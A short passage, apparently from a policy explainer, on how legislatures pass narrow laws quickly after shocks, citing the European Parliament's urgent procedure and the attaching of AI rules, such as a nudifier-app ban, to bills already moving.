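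Legislatures can also act quickly after a shock, particularly when the response is narrow. In the 2019–2024 term, the European Parliament used its urgent procedure for 61 laws, which took 1.7 months on average. Most responded to Brexit, the pandemic or the war in Ukraine. According to the Parliament, these laws were limited in scope, some were temporary, and there was broad agreement that they were needed. An AI incident could produce a similar law if legislators agreed on a specific remedy, such as a duty to report break-ins.

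Agreement is also easier when lawmakers can attach new rules to a bill that is already moving. The Parliament and the Council could add their ban on "nudifier" apps to the AI omnibus, which had to pass before August. In Congress, the only comparable bill available to supporters of new rules that summer was the defense bill, and its negotiators were considering controls on chip exports rather than duties on AI developers.
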